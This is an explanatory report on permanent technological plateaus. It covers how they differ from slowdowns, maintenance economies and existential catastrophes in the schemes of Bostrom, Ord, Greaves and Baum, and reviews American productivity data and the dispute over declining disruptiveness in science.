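# Permanent technological plateaus and how they differ from catastrophe

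## What does it mean for technology to settle into maintenance?

A technological plateau is a state in which capability stops rising at or somewhat above the present level, far below what is physically feasible. The plateau is permanent if capability never rises again. Society continues to function: engineers run the power grid and rebuild stations as they wear out, doctors treat patients with existing drugs and scanners, farmers sow familiar crops, and programmers patch software written generations earlier. This can go on for centuries without a breakthrough on the scale of electricity or antibiotics.

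Since the eighteenth century, economists have discussed economies that stop growing. Much later, philosophers who study humanity's long-term prospects, including Nick Bostrom, began to discuss permanent stagnation as an outcome separate from extinction. Artificial intelligence might keep discovery going by doing research, but it might also let a society get by without new discoveries by doing repairs.

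In a technological slowdown, capability rises more slowly, whereas on a plateau it stops rising. A plateau also differs from a maintenance economy, in which investment only replaces what wears out, so output per person stays constant. Either can occur without the other, because a plateau concerns what people know how to do, not what they produce and invest. If invention stopped tomorrow, poor countries could still grow for decades by building the grids and hospitals that rich countries already have. And a society could use every new invention to shorten the working day, which would hold output per person constant while its technology advanced.

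### Why slow growth is not a plateau

The level of technology is how much people can do with it. The growth rate is the percentage by which that level rises in a year. Because growth compounds, even a tiny rate raises the level enormously if it lasts long enough.

Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* shows that output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year on average since the late nineteenth century. If growth fell to 0.1% a year, output per person would rise by about 8% over an eighty-year life, which most people would hardly notice. Over 10,000 years, though, it would grow about 22,000-fold, so a society growing at that rate would be in a deep slowdown but nowhere near a plateau. For output per person to rise by no more than a tenth in 10,000 years, growth would have to average less than about 0.001% a year.

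A growth rate that keeps falling does not settle the matter either. Take two economies that both start with an output of 100 and growth of 1% a year:

- In one, output rises by the same amount, 1 unit, every year. Its growth rate sinks towards zero, but output has no ceiling, and after 10,000 years it stands at 101 times its starting level.
- In the other, the growth rate halves every century. Output approaches about 4.2 times its starting level and never passes it.

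After the first hundred years the two are almost indistinguishable, because in both, growth has halved and output has roughly doubled. A century of slowing growth is therefore poor evidence, on its own, about whether a ceiling lies ahead, since that depends on the process producing the growth.

### Capital, wear and the steady state

Keeping a society at a constant level takes work, because its equipment decays. Economists use "capital" for the machines, buildings, roads and software used to produce other things, and "depreciation" for the loss of capital as it wears out. Weil explains in *Physical Capital* that capital rusts, rots and weathers even when nobody uses it, and that a large fraction of all investment only replaces what has depreciated.

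The standard account of how this plays out comes from the American economist Robert Solow, who published it in 1956. Higgins (2023), in *Can China Catch Up with Greece*, writes the rule for capital as

K(next year) = (1 − δ) × K + s × Y

where K is capital, Y is output, δ (delta) is the share of capital that wears out in a year, and s is the share of output that goes to investment. Let output be 100 and let capital be worth three years' output, so 300. If 5% wears out each year, the loss is 15. If people invest 15% of output, they put back exactly 15. Net investment, which is investment minus depreciation, is zero. Next year's capital is again 300, and with a constant population and unchanging technology output is again 100. This is a steady state, and it is also the arithmetic of a maintenance economy.

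Investing more restarts growth only for a while, because each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before, while every machine wears out at the same rate. Assume, as economists often do, that 1% more capital yields about a third of 1% more output. If investment rises from 15% to 20% of output, capital grows until it is worth four years' output, when replacing worn-out machines takes the whole 20%. Output ends up about 15% higher and stays there. If investment instead falls from 15% to 10%, output falls by about 18% and then levels off. In this model neglect leads to a lower plateau rather than a collapse, but real systems such as power grids can fail all at once in ways that a single number for capital cannot represent.

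In the model, saving alone cannot produce lasting growth. In the Nobel lecture *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled adding technological progress because otherwise the model's only steady states would have constant income per person, which "could hardly be a valid picture of industrial capitalism". Solow regarded the case without progress as a defect to repair, but it can also be a starting point for describing a permanent plateau.

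The round numbers above are close to American ones. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets* values the country's fixed assets at $91.5 trillion at the end of 2024. The bureau's *Consumption of Fixed Capital* puts depreciation for that year at $4.80 trillion, about 5% of the stock. According to its *Shares of gross domestic income*, depreciation was 10% of gross domestic income, a measure of total output, in 1929 and 16.5% in 2024. The United States still adds to its capital every year, so it is not a maintenance economy, but upkeep already takes about a sixth of its output.

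On a plateau that bill could be smaller or larger. The official figure includes obsolescence as well as wear and tear, accidental damage and aging, according to *Accounting for Obsolescence*, a paper on the bureau's methods. A five-year-old computer that works perfectly loses value because better ones are on sale. If nobody invents a better computer, that loss disappears. But the depletion of natural resources could raise the bill. People mine the richest ores first, so each tonne of metal takes more energy and equipment over time. The ecological economist Herman Daly concluded from this that the cost of maintaining a constant stock must rise in the long run, although better methods of upkeep can lower it for short periods (Daly (1974), *The Economics of the Steady State*). A society with frozen technology would have no new methods to offset poorer ores. Its living standards could fall even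 if its capability stayed level, unless it recycled nearly everything or had very large reserves.

### Measuring technology by what is left over

Economists cannot count technology directly, so they infer it. A bakery that makes more bread from the same ovens, flour and hours of work has become more productive in a way that its inputs do not explain. For a whole economy, economists call this unexplained part total factor productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates its growth by subtracting the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of costs, from the growth of output (*Office of Productivity and Technology*). *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that the output of American private businesses outside farming rose by 2.6% in 2025 and their combined inputs by 1.7%, leaving total factor productivity growth of 0.8% after rounding.

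The leftover can be very large. Solow first calculated it in 1957, using American data from 1909 to 1949. Output per hour of work had doubled over that period, and more capital per worker accounted for only an eighth of the increase. Solow attributed the other seven-eighths to "technical change in the broadest sense", which includes more than new knowledge. The economist Edward Denison later split up American growth from 1929 to 1982 and credited 34% of it to the growth of knowledge. He attributed another 11% to labour and capital moving to better uses, such as farm workers taking factory jobs, and 11% to economies of scale, though Solow thought this last figure very insecure.

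Total factor productivity is an imperfect detector of plateaus. It could rise for years after invention had stopped, as managers learned to run existing equipment better. It could also stay flat while technology advanced, if worse organisation or policy cancelled the gains. Recent American figures at least show no plateau. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth at 0.6% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025. Even at the lower rate, the measure would double in less than 120 years.

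### From the stationary state to the steady-state economy

The idea that growth must end dates back to the start of modern economics. Adam Smith (1776), in *Of the Causes of Improvement in the productive Powers of Labour*, the first book of *The Wealth of Nations*, described a country that had acquired its "full complement of riches", meaning all that its soil, climate and situation allowed. It would have as much capital as its trades could use and as many people as its land could support, so competition would keep both profits and wages very low. Smith doubted that any country had yet reached this point, though Holland, where the government could borrow at 2%, seemed to be approaching it. China seemed to have stopped growing long before, but Smith blamed its laws and institutions and thought it might have become much richer under different ones, which implies that a society can stop growing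 well below its natural limit.

In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill argued that the richest countries were always on the verge of the stationary state and would very soon reach it if the "productive arts" stopped improving and capital stopped flowing abroad. Continued improvement kept delaying it. Solow's model gives much the same result in algebra. Mill thought a stationary state might be a good one. The industrial arts could still advance as successfully as ever, he argued, but improvements would shorten labour instead of adding to wealth.

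Daly's steady-state economy is a similar idea. It has a constant population and a constant stock of physical goods, maintained with the smallest possible flow of materials and energy. Daly measured its success by the services people get from each unit of that flow. They can raise this ratio by making goods last longer or by getting more use out of the goods they have. Both take ingenuity, and Daly wrote that the definition does not imply constant resource use, "much less static technology". Mill and Daly each proposed stopping one kind of growth while knowledge goes on improving, so neither ideal is a technological plateau.

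Daly (2008) points out in *Steady State Economy* that annual growth was negligible for most of history. That is a precedent for very slow progress more than for a plateau, since people developed farming, metalworking and writing during those same millennia.

"Secular stagnation", where "secular" means long-term, usually refers to a chronic lack of demand rather than a technological plateau. The American economist Alvin Hansen introduced the phrase in 1938, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived it in 2013. People want to save more than businesses want to invest, even at interest rates near zero, so the economy produces less than its technology allows. That technology may be advancing quickly. An economy on a plateau could employ everyone and run every factory at full capacity without getting any better at what it does. The two conditions can be linked, because a shortage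 of inventions leaves businesses with less to invest in.

### Three routes to a plateau

Societies might stop advancing because each further discovery takes more effort than anyone can supply, even if much remains to be discovered. In *Technological progress vs. diminishing returns*, Lindsey (2023), who writes for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, asks whether progress faces a firm limit. Lindsey thinks the most likely one would arise if an hour of research yielded less and less while population growth ended and the supply of researchers stopped rising. Such a limit would produce a plateau, whereas cultural and institutional resistance, which Lindsey compares to molasses, would only slow progress. Lindsey considers AI that automates research the most promising escape, since a society could then create as many researchers as it wanted. The case for a firm limit depends on diminishing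 returns to research, and Lindsey tells readers who doubt those to discount the conclusion accordingly.

Societies might also keep making discoveries but be unable to use them. A new drug does nothing for patients if no hospital can test or deliver it. The cause may be a weak link, an essential task that limits total output even when other tasks improve. Lindsey takes from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones the point that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The cause may also be law and custom, as Smith thought it was in China. These obstacles look less permanent than a shortage of discoveries, because the unused knowledge remains available to anyone who finds a way around them.

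Finally, people might choose to stop, or a government might force them to. Mill hoped that humanity would be "content to be stationary, long before necessity compels them to it", but his hope concerned wealth and population and left science free. To halt technology, the world would have to restrict research in every generation. Mill noted the main difficulty in passing: a country that falls far behind its neighbours in production risks its independence. This makes it dangerous for any country to stop alone, and the plateau would end for everybody if even one refused to stop. A chosen plateau would therefore need either an agreement that no state ever breaks or a single authority strong enough to enforce the halt.

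## How does a permanent plateau differ from a catastrophe?

Technology can stop advancing permanently without anyone dying. Research may become too hard, or a treaty may halt it, while daily life goes on as before. Several philosophers call this a catastrophe, though few other people would. They put it in the same broad category as an asteroid impact that kills everyone because they compare the future with what humanity could have become, not with how people live now.

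### Bostrom's four classes

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) defined an existential risk as a threat that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early or suffer the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". If the threat comes true, the result is an existential catastrophe.

The classification turns on technological maturity, which Bostrom defined as having capabilities that give a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could presumably send self-replicating probes to other stars, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds. The present world is a long way from that. There are four ways to fail:

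- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right. One example is a rich world of machines that have no conscious experience.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

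Permanent stagnation has three subclasses. In unrecovered collapse, the world permanently loses much of its present economic and technological capability. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds until humanity dies out without reaching maturity. Plateauing is the only subclass in which civilisation never collapses, but progress levels off far below maturity.

Bostrom thought that permanent collapse, recurrent collapse and plateauing each needed explaining. Survivors of a collapse would probably rebuild eventually, so a permanent collapse requires a reason why they never do, such as the loss of some critical resource. Recurrent collapse requires a more unusual cause, one that is strong enough to bring down civilisation everywhere but too weak to kill everyone, and liable to return each time whatever the survivors have learned. Rapid technological change made a plateau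 look less imminent, but a stable world government might block further change.

Bostrom has classified the plateau in different ways. *The Future of Humanity*, a 2009 essay, presented it simply as one of four families of possible futures, alongside extinction, recurrent collapse and posthumanity. An earlier scheme, from 2002, had a class of "crunches", in which humanity continues but permanently loses its chance to enhance itself. According to *Existential risk*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, possible crunches included political pressure that ends technological development and technology that proves too hard to develop.

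### Why badness is not part of the definition

A civilisation has stagnated permanently if it survives but never reaches maturity, however well its people live. Bostrom says that extinction and permanent stagnation can be identified by purely descriptive criteria, whereas identifying flawed realization and subsequent ruination requires a value judgement. He also says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, and could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain.

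A healthy, contented society that never invents anything again is an existential catastrophe by definition, whether or not it is a bad outcome. Bostrom thinks it would probably be an enormous loss, because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of good lives.

The scheme depends more on value judgments than this suggests. Elsewhere in the same paper, Bostrom requires existential risks to be "crushing", meaning that they cause death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. A comfortable plateau causes neither, unless quality of life is measured against the lives people would have led with mature technology. The general definition also refers to *desirable* development. Someone who sees nothing desirable in redesigned bodies and interstellar probes could agree that a plateau is permanent stagnation and still deny that it destroys any valuable potential.

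The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains how this kind of gap arises in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). A writer can replace the value terms in a definition with descriptive ones that seem to pick out the important cases, but readers with other values or factual beliefs may find that the two versions don't cover the same cases. For example, "never reaches technological maturity" is a good stand-in for "loses most of its potential" only for people who think most of the potential lies in mature technology.

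Calling a permanent plateau an existential catastrophe has practical consequences. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A permanent plateau is not OK by this rule, however pleasant it is. A policy that turned a 10% chance of extinction into a 10% chance of a comfortable plateau would therefore count as no improvement, although it might save billions of lives. Bostrom did not present maxipok as an absolute principle, and following it mechanically here would be hard to defend.

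### Four trajectories instead of four failures

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, drew the lines elsewhere. They distinguished four paths that civilisation could take:

- On a **status quo** trajectory, it stays broadly similar to what it is now.
- On a **catastrophe** trajectory, one or more events do it significant harm.
- On a **technological transformation** trajectory, radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course.
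- On an **astronomical** trajectory, it expands beyond its home planet.

Baum and colleagues group a plateau with the status quo and classify collapse, like extinction, as a catastrophe. Bostrom instead groups the plateau with collapse, since civilization never reaches technological maturity in either case. Both groupings are reasonable, because Baum and colleagues mainly compare a future with the present, while Bostrom compares it with the feasible maximum.

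A plateau corresponds only loosely to a "status quo" trajectory, though. A status quo trajectory can include technological advance, as long as the important features of civilisation remain recognisable. Baum and colleagues count world populations of both 9.5 billion and 13.5 billion in 2100 as status quo. They admit that the category is fuzzy, since it could mean continuity in the state of civilisation or in its trends. A plateau would preserve the current state of civilisation but end the current trend of rising capability.

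They consider the status quo unlikely to last into the distant future. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. Judging by how often major extinction events have occurred, something would probably destroy a civilisation like the present one well before then. Surviving that long may require radical new technology or settlements in space, either of which would end the status quo. They also cite the current speed of technological and social change, and the earlier upheavals that farming and industry brought.

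These reasons do not count equally against a plateau. Rapid change today suggests that a plateau is not about to begin, but it is weak evidence about a society in which progress has already stopped. The danger from asteroids and volcanoes suggests that a plateau would end, but is no reason to expect renewed progress. If civilisation levelled off next century and an asteroid destroyed it 50 million years later, Bostrom would still class its history as a failure because it would never have reached maturity.

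Baum and colleagues concede that they may underestimate how durable the present civilisation is, because breakthroughs and space travel could be hard to achieve and past upheavals may be a poor guide to the future. But they argue that people could just as easily overestimate its durability, because they are judging it from the inside.

### Ord's definition, and how much has to be lost

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts these catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia).

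A permanent plateau can meet the definition of an existential catastrophe. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, Ord writes that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its current state, anything that merely locks in that state is an existential catastrophe. Ord's example is "an irrevocable relinquishment of further technology progress". Ord grants that "catastrophe" may seem a strange word here and compares the case to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the choice may do lasting damage.

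It is harder to say which of Ord's three types a plateau would be. People and civilisation would both still exist, so by elimination it must be a dystopia, but a world with today's hospitals, music and friendships is not obviously terrible. The label fits better if "little value" means little compared with what was possible. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes a dystopia in its topic guide as "a civilization devoid of most value" and gives Ord's three varieties of dystopia, which are wanted by none, some or most of the people living in them. A plateau could be any of these. Research might become too hard even though nobody wants a plateau, a ruling group might impose one, or most people might be content to stop.

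Ord deliberately leaves vague how much potential has to go. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had earlier proposed a more measurable test: an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Greaves turns the proposal into an inequality. In simplified form, an event is an existential catastrophe if

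E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinct)]

where E(before) is the expected value of the future before taking the event into account, E(after) is its expected value given that the event happens, and E(extinct) is its value if humanity immediately and painlessly dies out. The threshold α (alpha) is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Some invented numbers show how the value of a permanent plateau affects whether locking it in is an existential catastrophe. If immediate extinction is worth 0, a permanent plateau 2 and a good mature future 100, and a plateau and a mature future are equally likely, the expected value is 51. A treaty that makes the plateau certain cuts the expected value to 2, a loss of 96%, so the treaty is an existential catastrophe. If the plateau is instead worth 60, because its people live well for a very long time, the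 treaty cuts the expected value from 80 to 60. This loss of 25% is below either threshold.

The result also depends on what people had reason to expect. If the plateau worth 2 was already 99% likely, the expected value starts at 2.98, and becoming certain of the plateau lowers it by only about a third. Under this test, a plateau that was already very likely is not a catastrophe, whereas in Bostrom's scheme it is permanent stagnation regardless of what people expected.

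A plateau also may not be an event. A century of slowly worsening returns to research is hardly an event in the way a treaty or a coup is. Greaves notes that one might for this reason not call it a catastrophe if humanity simply never settled space. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition compares humanity with the most optimistic future it could reach, so failing to achieve something wonderful counts as a catastrophe. They find it more natural to keep the word for events.

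### Plateau, collapse and extinction compared

| | Permanent plateau | Unrecovered collapse | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | None need follow from the halt itself, though people go on dying of diseases that research might have cured | Probably very many | Everyone |
| Suddenness | Usually gradual, but abrupt if a government imposes it | Fast after a nuclear war or pandemic, slow if resources run down | Immediate, or generations after a disaster that leaves few survivors |
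| Visibility | Low: it may look like a run of disappointing decades | Obvious, although survivors cannot know whether they will recover | Often obvious as it happens, with nobody left afterwards |
| Means of recovery | Skills, tools and institutions all remain | Farming probably returns, industry may not | None for humanity |
| Remedy | More research effort, better institutions, or an end to the ban | Food stocks, seeds, refuges and manuals prepared in advance | Prevention only |

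A permanent plateau never ends in renewed progress, so the row on recovery compares the knowledge and resources people would have, not what they would achieve. A plateau would leave them far better equipped than a collapse would. Baum and colleagues think survivors of a collapse would probably keep or regain farming, because they would remember it and could find productive crops. They are less sure about industry, which arose only once, in Britain, perhaps because of an unusual mix of costly labour, cheap energy and scientific culture. People have also already burned the most accessible fossil fuels. But rivers would still provide power, and ruined cities would contain plenty of processed metal. They tentatively put the odds that a society which lost industry would rebuild it at roughly even.

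A society on a plateau has none of these problems, but its people may not see an emergency. Convergence Analysis suggests that a plateau could set in very slowly, or without anyone recognising it as a catastrophe. People who have lost their power stations know what they need to rebuild, but people on a plateau would have to notice the lack of inventions that nobody has made.

### Hard cases

Suppose a war permanently reduced the world's capability to its level in 1900. Capability would then stay flat, as on a plateau, but because the world would have lost much of what it could do, Bostrom's label is unrecovered collapse. Baum and colleagues would call it a catastrophe trajectory. Ord's types fit less well, because a world with the railways, universities and large cities of 1900 is hardly one without civilisation, and it need not be a dystopia. If the survivors climbed back to today's level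 and then stopped for ever, the outcome would be plateauing in Bostrom's scheme, even if the war had killed most of humanity, because his subclasses of stagnation describe what happens to capability, not how many people die.

Bostrom's own example of a plateau is a regime that freezes technology. He suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and chemical manipulation of people's brains might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine an inescapable totalitarian regime that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. They place the existential catastrophe at the takeover rather than the eruption, because most of the damage was done by the time the volcano erupted.

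Under Bostrom's definition, it is unclear whether a plateau with a slight chance of escape counts as a catastrophe, since the loss may turn out not to be permanent. Greaves considers a dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown and argues that so small a chance should not stop it from counting. The expected-value test handles this case well, because the 99% loss counts as soon as the dictatorship takes hold.

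Bostrom counts a civilisation as mature if it could easily and quickly develop and deploy the technologies in question, whether or not it does. A society that could build them but declines to has therefore not stagnated. It might be a flawed realization, but only if the result is dismal and nobody can put it right. Bostrom's example is a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem with great technological powers that it never uses. A society that would need two centuries of research to reach maturity, and chooses never to begin, is on a plateau. The distinction depends heavily on "easily and quickly", and Bostrom does not say how quickly a society must be able to act.

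The choice also has to bind later generations. If each new generation can reopen the question, humanity still has its potential. Ord's example of relinquishing progress applies only when the decision is irrevocable.

**Progress that halts after maturity** is not stagnation, since almost nothing feasible remains to be invented. On a graph it would look just like a plateau, and telling the two apart requires knowing the feasible maximum. When progress stops because research gets too hard, a society's own scientists might be unable to tell whether they have reached that maximum. They have if no civilisation could ever get further, and the society is then mature, however modest its machines, but if a larger or more patient civilisation could have gone on, the society is on a plateau.

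If progress stalls for 300 years and then resumes, no existential catastrophe has occurred in Bostrom's sense, because the loss is not permanent. On the timescales that matter to Bostrom, even several million years can be a "brief" delay before humanity puts its resources to good use. Ord has considered what humanity would gain if progress were advanced by one year but humanity still ended on the same date. It would skip a year at the current quality of life and add one at the final quality, which could be much higher. In a 300-year stall, humanity instead spends 300 extra years at the stalled level and loses 300 at the final one, which is 0.00003% of a future lasting a billion years.

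The stall lasts about twelve generations. Halfway through, people might have good evidence that progress had ended permanently, and the event that began the stall could then count as an existential catastrophe under the expected-value test. When progress restarts, expected value rises suddenly and by a large amount. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's term for the unexpected happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

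## Has technological progress already slowed?

Since the early 1970s, output per hour of work has mostly grown more slowly in the United States and other rich countries than in the decades before. Some economists take this as a sign that technology itself is advancing more slowly. Others blame faulty statistics, regulation or a change in what people buy. A separate dispute is over whether scientific papers and patents are becoming less disruptive, as a widely reported 2023 study found.

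### The case for a slowdown after 1970

The American economist Tyler Cowen popularised the idea that technological progress has slowed in *The Great Stagnation*, a short e-book from 2011. Cowen argued that the United States had grown rich on "low-hanging fruit", meaning large, easy gains that could be made only once. Settlers had farmed free land. Inventors working between about 1880 and 1940 had turned older science into electric power, cars, refrigeration and better sanitation. Schools and universities had taken in clever children who would once have had little education. By the 1970s most of these gains had been made, and from 1973 the median American income grew much more slowly. Cowen wrote that, apart from computers and smartphones, the basic equipment of life had changed little compared with the changes his grandmother saw.

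Cowen called the result a technological plateau, but in this report's terms it was a slowdown. He expected it to end, as the phrase "Will (Eventually) Feel Better" in his subtitle shows.

Robert Gordon, another American economist, applied the argument to a longer period in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). Gordon calls the years from 1870 to 1970 a special century. In 1870 most American households carried their own water, burned wood or coal, and travelled no faster than a horse or a steam train. By 1970 nearly all of them had running water and electricity, most had a car, and jets had been crossing the country for a decade. Many of these changes, such as replacing horses with engines, could happen only once. Airliners today fly no faster than they did in 1970. In Gordon's view, progress since 1970 has been rapid mainly in entertainment, communication and computing, which make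 up a small part of people's spending. Gordon estimates that output per hour grew about 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6% a year from 1970 to 2014.

Output per person gives a bleaker picture, but it is a poor guide to technological progress. Lindsey points out that since 2000 it has grown in the United States at only half its twentieth-century rate. In Britain it rose by a total of 1.5% between 2007 and 2021, about 0.1% a year, and in Italy it was slightly lower in 2021 than in 2000. However, the pandemic was still depressing output in 2021, and output per person also falls when more of the population retires. Italian firms could buy the same machines and read the same journals as German ones throughout those two decades, so Italy's stagnation was not caused by a halt in the world's technological progress.

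### Other explanations for the weak figures

GDP mostly counts what people pay for, so it misses much of the value of a free map, encyclopedia or video call. Technology may have kept up its old pace without the statistics showing it, but only if the unmeasured value is very large. If American output per hour had kept growing by 2.8% a year after 1970 instead of 1.6%, it would have been about two-thirds higher by 2014. To make up the difference, free digital goods would need to be worth two-thirds of the economy's recorded output, and the shortfall began some twenty years before the web existed. The statistics also undervalued earlier inventions such as antibiotics, so mismeasurement explains a slowdown only if it has got worse.

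Cowen thinks the official figures overstate growth. Statisticians value much of what governments do at its cost, so extra spending raises recorded output even if the public gets nothing more for it. Cowen makes a similar argument about American health care and education, where he sees large increases in spending with little improvement in results.

A shift to services could slow average productivity growth without slowing invention in any industry. Suppose output per hour rises by 3% a year in factories and by 1% in services such as nursing and teaching. If each makes up half the economy, the average is 2%. As factories grow more efficient, their goods get cheaper and people spend more of their income on services. Once services make up 80% of the economy, the average is 1.4%, although growth within each sector is unchanged. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol,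 who described it in the 1960s.

Rich countries' shift towards services cannot explain why productivity growth has also slowed within American manufacturing. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth in manufacturing output per hour at 0.1% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 0.3% since 2019, compared with an average of 2.0% since 1987.

Regulation may have kept inventions from spreading. Lindsey argues that research can produce a prototype, but the economy gains only when people build the invention widely, and American permitting rules make almost any large project slow and expensive. Limits on housing also price workers out of the cities where they would produce the most. Lindsey traces part of this to hostility towards large-scale technology that arose with the environmental movement in the 1960s, which roughly fits the timing of the slowdown. As a warning,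 Lindsey cites the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device that Greeks built over 2,000 years ago to predict the positions of the Sun and Moon. Its makers apparently never thought of using the same techniques for something like a clock. If regulation is the main cause of the slowdown, knowledge has advanced faster than output suggests, and better laws could let people use more of that knowledge.

New technology can also take decades to raise output, because firms have to reorganise their work around it. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work. Solow joked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The gains from computers did appear in the statistics about ten years later. Cowen cites growth in output per hour of 2.8% a year from 1996 to 2000 and 3.8% from 2000 to 2004, but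 the boom lasted less than a decade.

### The American record up to 2026

The latest figures are better. Gordon's estimates below cover the whole economy, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimates cover businesses outside farming, so small differences between them mean little.

| Period | Growth of US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 (Gordon) | 2.8% |
| 1970–2014 (Gordon) | 1.6% |
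| 1947–2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 2.2% |
| 2007–2019 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 1.5% |
| 2019–2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 2.3% |

Productivity growth since late 2019 has returned to roughly the post-war average. According to Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity*, the improvement is clearest from the end of 2022 to late 2025, when growth averaged 2.6% a year, compared with 1.1% from 2013 to 2018. AI chatbots began to spread at the start of that period, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the improvement.

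In November 2026 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported that output per hour had risen 2.1% in the year to the third quarter. The bureau raised that figure to 2.4% in December. Either figure shows that American productivity is still growing and that AI has not yet transformed output across the whole economy. If AI had made the average worker 10% more productive within the year, the increase would have shown up even in a rough measure.

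A smaller contribution from AI is much harder to detect, because nobody knows how fast output per hour would have grown without it. Output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment, use what they have more fully, or lose their least productive staff. *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years*, a press report in The Standard, linked the strong growth of 2025 to heavy business investment in AI. But building a data centre adds to output before its computers have helped anyone work faster.

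The productivity estimates also change when the data are revised. Early in 2026 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its figures for hours worked over six quarters of 2024 and 2025 without changing output, which raised measured productivity even though actual productivity had not changed. The December revision raised productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%.

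It would take years to be sure of a lasting change. An economy whose output per hour grows by 2.3% a year ends a decade only about 8% ahead of one growing at 1.5%. Computers also took a long time to show up in productivity figures, so a small effect from AI so far is weak evidence of its eventual effect.

### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

Economic output responds to an invention only after firms use it. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to observe innovation earlier. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, they analysed about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010, and concluded that both had become much less disruptive.

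Their measure, the CD index (for "consolidation" and "disruption"), uses citations. If a paper makes older work obsolete, later authors should cite the new paper and stop citing the work it drew on. If it builds on older work, they should go on citing both. The formula is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. Suppose that five later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it along with some of its references, and three cite only the references. The score is (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.3. Scores run from −1 for the most consolidating work to 1 for the most disruptive.

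James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A paper can score low and still be important. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper, which used established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22 but led to a Nobel Prize.

Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score of papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. For patents on drugs and medicine, it fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. Verbs such as "produce" and "determine" also became less common in titles, while "improve" and "use" became more common.

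However, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant. The average fell because the number of less disruptive ones grew. The number of breakthroughs matters more than the average in judging whether progress will plateau. If breakthroughs keep arriving at the same rate and each adds about as much as the last, capability rises at a steady rate without a ceiling.

### The missing references

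A paper's score on the index can be too high if the database is missing its list of references. In the example above, no later paper would appear to cite those references, so B and R would both be zero, and all seven papers that cite the new paper would count towards F. The score would rise from 0.3 to 7/7, or 1, the maximum.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) report in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that this happened on a large scale. They found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of exactly 1, which a bug in the plotting software had dropped from the original study's charts of the distribution. Most of the patents had no recorded references, and the same was true of top-scoring papers in an open database that they could inspect more fully. They then checked a random sample of the original documents and found that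 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents with no recorded references did have some. Records with missing references were more common in earlier years, so the average score would have fallen as record-keeping improved, regardless of what scientists were doing. When the scores of 1 were excluded, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

*Nature* published a version of this critique in August 2026. Its title claims only that such errors "can partially drive" the decline. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where Holst works, went further in its announcement, saying that correcting the errors removes almost all of the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, added that this does not mean science is becoming more groundbreaking.

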